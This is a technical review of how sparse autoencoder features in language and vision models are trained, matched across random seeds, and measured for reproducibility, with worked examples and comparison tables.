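# Reproducibility in Interpretability Research: How Training Pipelines Shape Sparse Autoencoder Features and Circuits

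## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and what it means to reproduce a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers work with activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Reproducibility problems start at the first step, because the most popular method for breaking up a network can return different parts each time someone runs it.

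### Why single neurons are a poor unit

Individual neurons, the single entries in the activation vector, are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a tiny language model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer (the block that processes each token separately). One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

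If a model represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features, a pigeonhole argument that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out. Superposition is the name for this packing of many features into fewer dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it by training a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more, along overlapping directions, when they were rarely active. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same two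 conditions for superposition, that few features are active at once and that some interference is tolerable.

Training can favour a neuron that fires for several features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires for only one feature, but ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for two. This result helped persuade the team to stop trying to build models with fewer mixed neurons and to analyse trained models instead.

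### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts at a time. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and turns z back into an approximation of h:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

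The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The activation h has d entries and z has F, where F is the width of the SAE and is usually far larger than d. The function σ keeps the entries of z from going negative and helps set most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction to add. The rebuilt activation is a constant vector plus a short weighted sum of these directions.

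Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{reg}(z)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes activity in z, for instance by summing all the strengths (an L1 penalty), and α sets its weight. Some SAEs drop this term because σ already limits how many entries are nonzero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can copy its input without separating anything if there is no pressure towards sparsity, and that it loses information if there is too much. Developers also fix each column of W_dec at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

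Suppose a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation (3, 4) from three available directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of (1, 0) plus four of (0, 1) reconstruct it exactly, and so do five units of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The L1 penalty is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favors the single direction, regardless of whether the language model itself uses it.

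The word "feature" can mean either the thing a model supposedly represents or the unit an SAE learns. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the learned units "latents" to keep the two apart. Reproducibility questions mostly concern the learned unit and its direction. A dictionary is the full set of those directions from one training run.

There is no ground truth for the features an SAE should learn. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of SAE quality and found nothing satisfactory. The loss is not enough because, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure.

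### The pipeline, and where laboratories differ

Getting from a language model to a labelled feature takes a series of decisions, and two laboratories can differ on every one. Bricken's team at Anthropic, Gao's at OpenAI and Lieberum's at Google DeepMind all published their methods. DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

| Step | Bricken and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
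|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 family, one late layer | Gemma 2, three sites in every layer of the two smaller models |
| Text | The Pile, 250 tokens from each passage | 64-token passages | Text like Gemma 1's training data |
| Scaling | Subtraction of a learned offset | Every activation centred, then set to length one | One constant for all activations at a site |
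| Width | 512 to 131,072 | Up to 16 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty | Only the k largest strengths survive (TopK) | A learned threshold per feature (JumpReLU) |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 40 billion for the largest | 4 to 16 billion |

Researchers first choose a model, a layer and a body of text, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. Gao's team took activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. They wanted a layer late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

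Next, researchers run the model over the text, collect the activations and shuffle them. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and shuffled them in buckets of roughly a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but said they had not checked this systematically. Researchers then scale the activations, because their raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Without scaling, the same α would mean a strong penalty in one layer and a weak one in another. Gao's rule removes the differences in length between tokens, while Lieberum's keeps them.

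Once the width and sparsity rule are set, the random seed determines the random choices in a training run, most importantly the starting weights. In Gemma Scope, the decoder directions start out random and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose. Citing private communication with the DeepMind team, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. If two Gemma Scope dictionaries contain similar features, some of that similarity may therefore come from the shared start.

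Some features stop firing during training. Gao's team saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken's team paused at four points in training, randomly sampled inputs with a preference for poorly reconstructed ones, and reset the dead features to point toward those inputs. This adds randomness in the middle of a run. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that changing the penalty made such resets unnecessary for one type of SAE. The teams also defined "dead" differently. Gao's team counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, while Bricken's team used 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million tokens.

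To label a feature, Bricken's team showed the language model Claude 2 up to 49 text examples and had it write a description. In a new session, Claude 2 used the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on about sixty other examples. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is an automatic interpretation score. Gao's team judged a careful version of this too expensive and used simple word patterns instead. They also warned of the known problem that a description can score well even when it is too broad. For example, "stop" can earn a high score for a feature that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

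In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues report training an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Its features got a higher median automatic interpretability score than those of the real model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on one particular token, which is easy to describe. So a good label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

Intervening on a feature is a stricter test. Researchers subtract the feature's contribution, or hold it at a high value, and observe how the output changes. When Bricken's team removed a feature for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, as expected from the feature's label. The autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on these later effects, so the check is fairly independent.

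### Circuits and transcoders

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with an easy-to-read circuit for computing the absolute value of a number. One neuron passes on positive inputs, another passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, and the output adds the two. In a language model, the components may be neurons, attention heads (which move information between tokens) or SAE features. To find a circuit, researchers have to choose the prompts, the way of switching components off and the cut-off for what stays in the circuit, so two teams can disagree about a circuit even when they use the same dictionary.

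Sharkey and colleagues stress that SAE features describe what is present at one point in the network but not how the next step uses it. A transcoder partly addresses this limit. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so each feature links a pattern in the input to an effect on the output. A cross-layer transcoder writes to several later layers. Researchers use such tools to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

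### Three questions about reproducibility

Training an SAE twice with the same code can give different results. The Gemma Scope training jobs drew activations from shared servers that kept replacing old data with new. Lieberum and colleagues note that because the jobs ran at different speeds, they did not all see the same data, or see it in the same order. The team thought the gain in efficiency was well worth it, but the code and the seed alone may not be enough to rebuild one of those SAEs.

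Bricken and colleagues tested whether a new seed gives the same features by retraining both the language model and the SAE, which is more demanding than retraining the SAE alone. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, and they took this as a sign that the features were "'real', or at least reproducible". Paulo and Belrose changed nothing but the SAE's seed, matched features by direction, and found that only 30% were shared in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B. The two numbers measure different things on very different models, so neither refutes the other.

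One test of reproducibility is whether another laboratory, using its own pipeline, reaches the same conclusion. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reported an early example in a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*. He trained an SAE on a different one-layer model with his own code, found a significant fraction of the features interpretable, and concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. He confirmed a claim about the method, which didn't require finding the same features, and he could hardly have expected to find them in a different model.

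Nanda also found that more than half of his features almost never fired, and that nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared with new seeds, which suggested to him that it reflected something about the model, but he could not work out what it meant. Bricken's team also found a cluster of very rare features and suspected that it was an artefact of SAE training. A result can evidently recur across runs without anyone knowing whether it comes from the model or from the SAE.

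### The hope of a complete list

Early work aimed for a complete list of a model's features, rather than a useful sample. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" so that they could make statements beginning with "no feature" or "every feature". They hoped to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to show that a model has no deception features at all, since a model that represents the world will represent its unpleasant parts. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) linked the idea to guarantees like "a model will never lie", which average performance on test data cannot provide. He also called the idea vague and highly speculative.

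Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which an SAE of unlimited width would return, and that narrower SAEs give a coarser summary of it. They took no position on whether models really consist of features, and allowed that the "correct number" of features might not be a well-posed question. Anthropic's announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, was bolder, and described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". By the following year, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, the team had found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is several orders of magnitude larger than the model studied in 2023.

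Paulo and Belrose point out that the hope for SAEs seems to assume that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Changing the seed is an easy way to test this, because a complete list of features should not depend on the starting weights. If runs find different features, a single true list could still exist, since each run may return a different part of a list much longer than the dictionary. But then no single run is complete, and a safety case that relies on a feature being absent fails if another run finds it.

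A feature that reliably fires on deceptive text can serve as an alarm for monitoring even if there are other correct ways to divide up the activations. The operator still has to find and test the feature again whenever someone retrains the SAE, since the new dictionary may not contain it.

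## How two sets of learned features are compared

To find an old feature in a retrained dictionary, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which new feature, if any, is the same one. The rule can't rely on a feature's position in the list. Reordering the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way doesn't change what the SAE computes, and nothing in training puts the features of two runs in the same order. When Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, feature 1817 in the first and feature 66 in the second both fired on adverbs such as "often".

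A comparison starts with a table of the similarity between each feature in one dictionary and each feature in the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest score is the mean maximum cosine, which is the highest cosine between each feature in dictionary A and any feature in dictionary B, averaged over the features in A. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this score to a 2022 report that compared learned dictionaries with known features and with dictionaries of other sizes. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour suits comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes because the two don't need to have the same number of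 features.

Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The nearest neighbours of A1, A2 and A3 are B1, B2 and B2, so the average similarity is (0.95 + 0.62 + 0.75)/3, or 0.77. This average counts B2 twice and omits B3. The score also depends on which set the comparison starts from. Starting from the B features gives an average of 0.76.

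One-to-one matching gives each feature in A a different partner in B and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, it matches A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for an average of (0.95 + 0.58 + 0.75)/3, or 0.76. A2 is not matched with its nearest neighbour, B2, because A3 is closer to B2. Three features allow only six pairings, but the number grows so quickly with width that researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the width. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that it took a few hours to match 65,536 features on an ordinary multi-core processor.

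In practice the two methods mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, both methods matched 97.8% of the features that either one matched.

Neither method corrects for duplicate features. If both runs contain many copies of one direction, those copies match each other closely and raise the average. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on the image model CLIP. With one version of their method, 5,564 of the features were near-copies of others, and the mean one-to-one cosine between seeds was 0.85. Adding a penalty on similar features that fire together left only one duplicate and lowered the mean cosine to 0.78, although the resulting dictionary is plainly more useful.

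### The 0.7 threshold

One-to-one matching pairs every feature with another, even when it has no real counterpart, so researchers need a cut-off for calling two features the same. They commonly use a cosine similarity of 0.7, which two of the three pairs in the example pass.

Paulo and Belrose match the dictionaries twice, once by encoder and once by decoder, because a feature's encoder row, which determines what it responds to, can drift away from its decoder direction during training. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. If A3 and B2 had an encoder cosine of 0.5, only one feature in the example would count as shared.

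Two features with the same decoder direction can have different effects if their encoders differ. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, showed this with an artificial case, copying trained SAEs and shuffling the encoder rows among the features while leaving the decoder unchanged. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1. But removing the partner did not reproduce the effect of removing the original in any of 640 pairs, because the two fired on different inputs.

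Figures from Paulo and Belrose give the 0.7 threshold some support. Where their encoder and decoder matchings picked different partners, the average cosine similarity was 0.33, so a typical mismatch falls well below the threshold. This is a good reason to trust the pairs that pass but a weaker reason to reject those that fail, since the average was only 0.72 where the two matchings agreed, and some of those pairs must also fall below 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE and found that a stricter threshold always lowered the share of features that recurred but didn't change the ranking of the types. Comparisons between types at one threshold are therefore safer than any absolute percentage of "shared" features.

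A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a fairly loose threshold for calling two features the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

### PW-MCC: one number for two dictionaries

Song and colleagues propose reporting the average over all pairs, with no cut-off. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with F features each, with directions a and b, it is

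$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Apart from the absolute value, this is the Hungarian average, and it gives 0.76 for the example. The absolute value makes two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That suits theories in which a feature's strength can be negative, but in most SAEs strengths cannot go below zero, and there opposite directions have opposite effects.

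Song's team tested PW-MCC by training several SAEs on synthetic data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. PW-MCC between runs rose and fell with the recovery of the true features and ended at similar values, so it can serve as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown. The two scores diverged when the SAE was too wide. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the match to the true features was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because several learned features could represent the same true feature about equally well and different runs produced different ones. A low PW-MCC can therefore result from spare capacity as well as from wrong features.

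The average also doesn't show how agreement is distributed across features. If 70% of features match perfectly and the rest have cosines of 0.16, PW-MCC is about 0.75, the same as if every pair had a cosine of 0.75. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator who relies on one particular feature. Song's team therefore breaks the score down by how often features fire. On Pythia 160M, the mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

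Cosine similarity roughly tracks similarity in meaning. The team had a language model describe both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, while pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Because the top group spans 0.58 to 1, the result does not establish whether 0.7 is the right cut-off.

### Reappearance probability: one number for each feature

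Gerasimov and colleagues score single features. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and chose one as the anchor, which leaves N = 95 for comparison. For feature i of the anchor, with direction e, they count the other runs that contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7, and divide by N:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

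The bold 1 equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. They call a feature stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparison runs, a stable feature appears in at least 91 and an unstable one in at most four.

These cut-offs are reliable only with many runs. With five comparison runs, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.2, and a feature whose true probability is 0.6 would appear in all five about 8% of the time and look perfectly stable. Because the threshold is hard, a feature whose closest counterpart has a cosine of 0.69 in every run scores 0, while one with a cosine of 0.71 in every run scores 1. The estimate also uses only decoder directions and allows several features to match the same counterpart, so duplicates can all count as stable.

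### How much similarity chance produces

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. But the nearest-neighbour rule picks the best of F candidates, and the best of many random draws lies well above the average. It is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, the natural logarithm of F is about 9.7, and the formula gives 0.16, a slight overestimate. The number of features has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, so a million features would raise the figure only to 0.19. Dimension matters much more, and 16,384 features in 128 dimensions would give about 0.39 by chance. An average of 0.4 would therefore show real agreement in GPT-2 but would barely exceed chance in a 128-dimensional toy model. Chance matters less when counting pairs above 0.7, since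 a similarity of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero in 768 dimensions.

Comparison with random dictionaries can show that features do not match across seeds even when the training loss has levelled off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, Liu studied SAEs for a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Similarity between seeds was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries at that point, but it climbed for more than 1,000 further epochs and settled at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. Someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that the features do not reproduce.

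Liu derived the random level from the statistics of the largest of many inner products, and the predicted level was within 0.03% of that in simulated dictionaries with 128 to 1,024 dimensions. On a late layer of Pythia 410M, dictionaries of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random after enough training. The highest possible ratio depends on the random level, so the larger model's higher ratios don't mean that its features are more reproducible. The random level in the arithmetic model is about 0.30, which limits scores to 3.3 times random, while the limit in 1,024 dimensions is above 7 times random for a dictionary of 10,000 features.

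In the same work, Liu warns about resetting dead features during training. After a reset, similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without resets. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics. A plausible mechanism is that resets point dead features at particular inputs, which may well be similar in both runs.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also found that similarity lagged behind loss, with decoder similarity still within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction looked converged. Longer training made the features' directions agree more, but agreement in when they fire and how they affect the model lagged behind. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent, because nine runs give 36 pairs and each run appears in eight of them. Many error bars are calculated without accounting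 for this dependence.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat when real activations cluster around a common mean. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia 160M into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.36 between cluster centres. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this to 0.002. Without that correction, any method that keeps its directions close to the mean will look stable, regardless of what it has learned.

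Shared starting weights also inflate similarity scores. In the same paper, ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M from random starts had a mean matched cosine of 0.80. This rose to 0.89 when both decoders started from the same cluster centres. The paper recommends plotting similarity throughout training, because runs that begin far apart and converge show that the data are pulling them together, while high similarity between runs that started out identical is not evidence of this.

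As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues kept the whole pipeline but trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the language model had learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, although automatic interpretation scores could still be high, as they were for Bricken's shuffled model.

### Comparing when features fire

Cosine similarities between feature directions are meaningful only if both dictionaries describe the same activation space. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that two transformers trained on the same task from different seeds store their activations in bases that differ by an apparently random rotation. Researchers who retrain the language model as well as the SAE can instead correlate feature activations over the same text, as Bricken and colleagues did.

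Even when two sets of features share a space, it is useful to compare how strongly they fire as well as their directions. Choi and colleagues pair features by direction and then correlate the strengths within each pair. (They abbreviate this score as MCC, which Song's paper uses for a comparison of directions.) One SAE type they tested nearly equalled the best method on directions but did much worse on strengths. On synthetic data with 6,144 known features, a standard SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with a mean cosine of 0.97, but its strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.78. Solving for the best strengths with the directions held fixed raised the correlation to 0.96, so most of the error was in the encoder, which a comparison of decoder directions does not test.

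Correlation ignores overall scale, so a feature that always fires twice as strongly as its partner still has a perfect correlation with it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also reports, after matching, the overlap between the sets of features active on each input and the size of the error between the two lists of activation strengths.

Measures of how similarly two features fire have their own chance level, which can be high. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on models of patient data. Matched features had a cosine similarity of 0.735 between their decoder directions and 0.731 between their firing over time. The random baselines were 0.029 for direction and 0.398 for firing, so the firing score exceeded chance by much less. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics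 equations, also compares its matched cosines with those of random dictionaries and reports the correlation of firing separately. Any firing measure also depends on the data researchers run through the model. A rare feature may fire only a few times, and two different features can look identical if the sample contains no inputs on which they fire differently.

### Comparing the space that features span

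Two runs can cover the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose one dictionary contains the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. At a threshold of 0.7, no features match, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

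Gerasimov and colleagues measure this kind of agreement for groups of features. They apply a singular value decomposition to the directions of all unstable features in one run to find the r perpendicular directions that capture the most variation. They then calculate the share of the variation among another run's unstable features that these r directions capture, and compare it with the share captured by that run's own best r directions. In GPT-2 the two shares were close.

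An operator cannot tell from a high overlap which new feature, or which mixture of new features, replaces an old one. The measure also becomes less informative as r grows, because r random directions out of d capture about r/d of anything, and the overlap is always complete when r = d.

### Comparing what features do

If two features are the same, removing either one should change the model's output in the same way. Li tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a set of vectors), with five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. He subtracted a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Then he did the same with the feature's one-to-one match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

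Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. Pairs rarely passed by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. No pair passed with either cosine below about 0.7, but in the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 also failed.

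The geometry explains much of this. At the layer where the edit happens, the relative error between the two features' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.7, the error cannot fall below 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25, even with perfectly matched firing. Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict which pairs would pass and got 0.71 for the encoder but 0.96 for the decoder. A match at 0.7 may be enough to say that two features concern the same topic, but it is a poor basis for swapping one for the other in an intervention.

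The formula can be computed without running the later layers, and a rule based on it mispredicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It cannot fully replace the full test, because one pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images. Ablation is also limited, since it covers only the inputs a researcher tries and requires a partial run of the model for every feature. Li's results also come from image models with SAEs trained on 4,000 images each, so the pass rates may not apply to language models.

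*Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission on OpenReview, tests the matching methods themselves. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it compares cosine matching with optimal transport, which can split one feature's match among several others. It judges the matches by their ablation effects and by substitution tests, in which one feature replaces its supposed counterpart.

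## What changes when only the random seed changes

The simplest reproducibility test keeps the language model, the text and every setting fixed, and retrains the SAE from different starting weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported early on that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small learned similar features from two seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite that paper and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds share more than 90% of their features.

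Braun's team had already found one exception. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the language model's output, without requiring them to reconstruct the activations, two seeds gave quite different features. The features were similar again when the team added a loss term that kept the activations in later layers close to the originals. Agreement between seeds therefore depended on the training objective as well as the model.

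### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, by then a standard choice, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B came from an SAE four times as wide, with about 131,000 features.

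Both figures are the same in Paulo and Belrose's January 2025 version and in the version published at ICLR 2026. But an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both work, gives 53% for the same layer, width, number of tokens and matching rule. This 11-point gap between two accounts of the same setup is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. The share of features with no match in any comparison run fell from 58% with one run to about 35% with eight.

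If every feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would miss all eight times. The real share is nearly thirty times higher, so some features must match repeatedly while others almost never do. The decline also fitted a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many seeds were used, although nine runs are limited evidence for extrapolating.

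### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues saw this division directly by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. A broader comparison in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for the same model, layer and width, so these shares are approximate too.

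The unstable share varies a good deal by layer. In GPT-2, at the same width, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Some Pythia settings did not follow this trend. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Two studies from November 2026 add more models. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Pythia 70M with three seeds. With 64 features active per token, 64% of features had matches in both other runs. With 256 active, only 3.4% did. Most of the features were then dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared seeds on ten models,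 from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 70B, and found that between 44% and 68% of a dictionary's features had a match in another run.

### Why the headline figures differ

| Study | Model and site | Width | Runs | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | 2 | Encoder and decoder both match in the other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | About 131,000 | 2 | Same | 30% |
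| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 96 | Decoder matches, averaged over the other runs | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Same | 16,384 | 96 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | 3 | Decoder matches in both other runs | 64% |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, residual stream | 2,048 to 32,768 | Usually 5 | Decoder matches, averaged over the other runs | 44–68% |

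The 42% figure should be compared with 75% rather than 52%, because 42% and 75% are both the average chance that a feature has a match in one other run. The definition of "stable" also differs between rows. A feature with an 80% chance of a match in each run would pass Lim's test, which uses two comparison runs, about 64% of the time, but would almost never pass Gerasimov's, which uses 95 runs.

Width cannot fully explain the remaining gap between 42% and 75%. Gerasimov's team also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, close to the setting Paulo and Belrose used, and found that 57% of features were stable. Each stable feature matched in at least 95% of the other runs, so the average chance of a match across all features was at least 54%.

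Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens, and both studies found that longer training makes features more repeatable, so the difference in training length should have produced a gap in the opposite direction. In Gerasimov's GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even at 10 billion tokens. The part of the model the autoencoder is trained on has no consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in MLP outputs than in the residual stream for GPT-2 and SmolLM, a family of small language models, but not for Pythia.

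The matching rule is probably a large part of the answer, since Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match as well as the decoder. The EleutherAI post gives some idea of the rule's effect. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, just over 30% counted as different under a lenient rule that required the encoder and decoder matchings to agree but set no minimum cosine. Under the full rule, 47% counted as different in a dictionary a quarter of that size, and overlap fell as width increased. The studies also used different text, so measuring how much each difference contributed would require applying both rules to the same dictionaries.

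All the studies in the table use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which Gerasimov's team took from Leask and colleagues. Leask's team added features from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests that they carried new information. For Gemma Scope, the same team chose a threshold of 0.4. A fixed threshold may therefore be stricter on some models than on others.

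Paulo and Belrose point to smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE to explain the early reports of over 90% overlap. The type of SAE is the better explanation, because they found more overlap in SAEs with an L1 penalty, and under 1% of features were unstable in Gerasimov's. Size is not a convincing reason in Braun's case, because those dictionaries started with 46,080 features and the one that the team analysed most closely still had about 26,000 alive, which isn't much smaller than the Pythia dictionary with 42% overlap.

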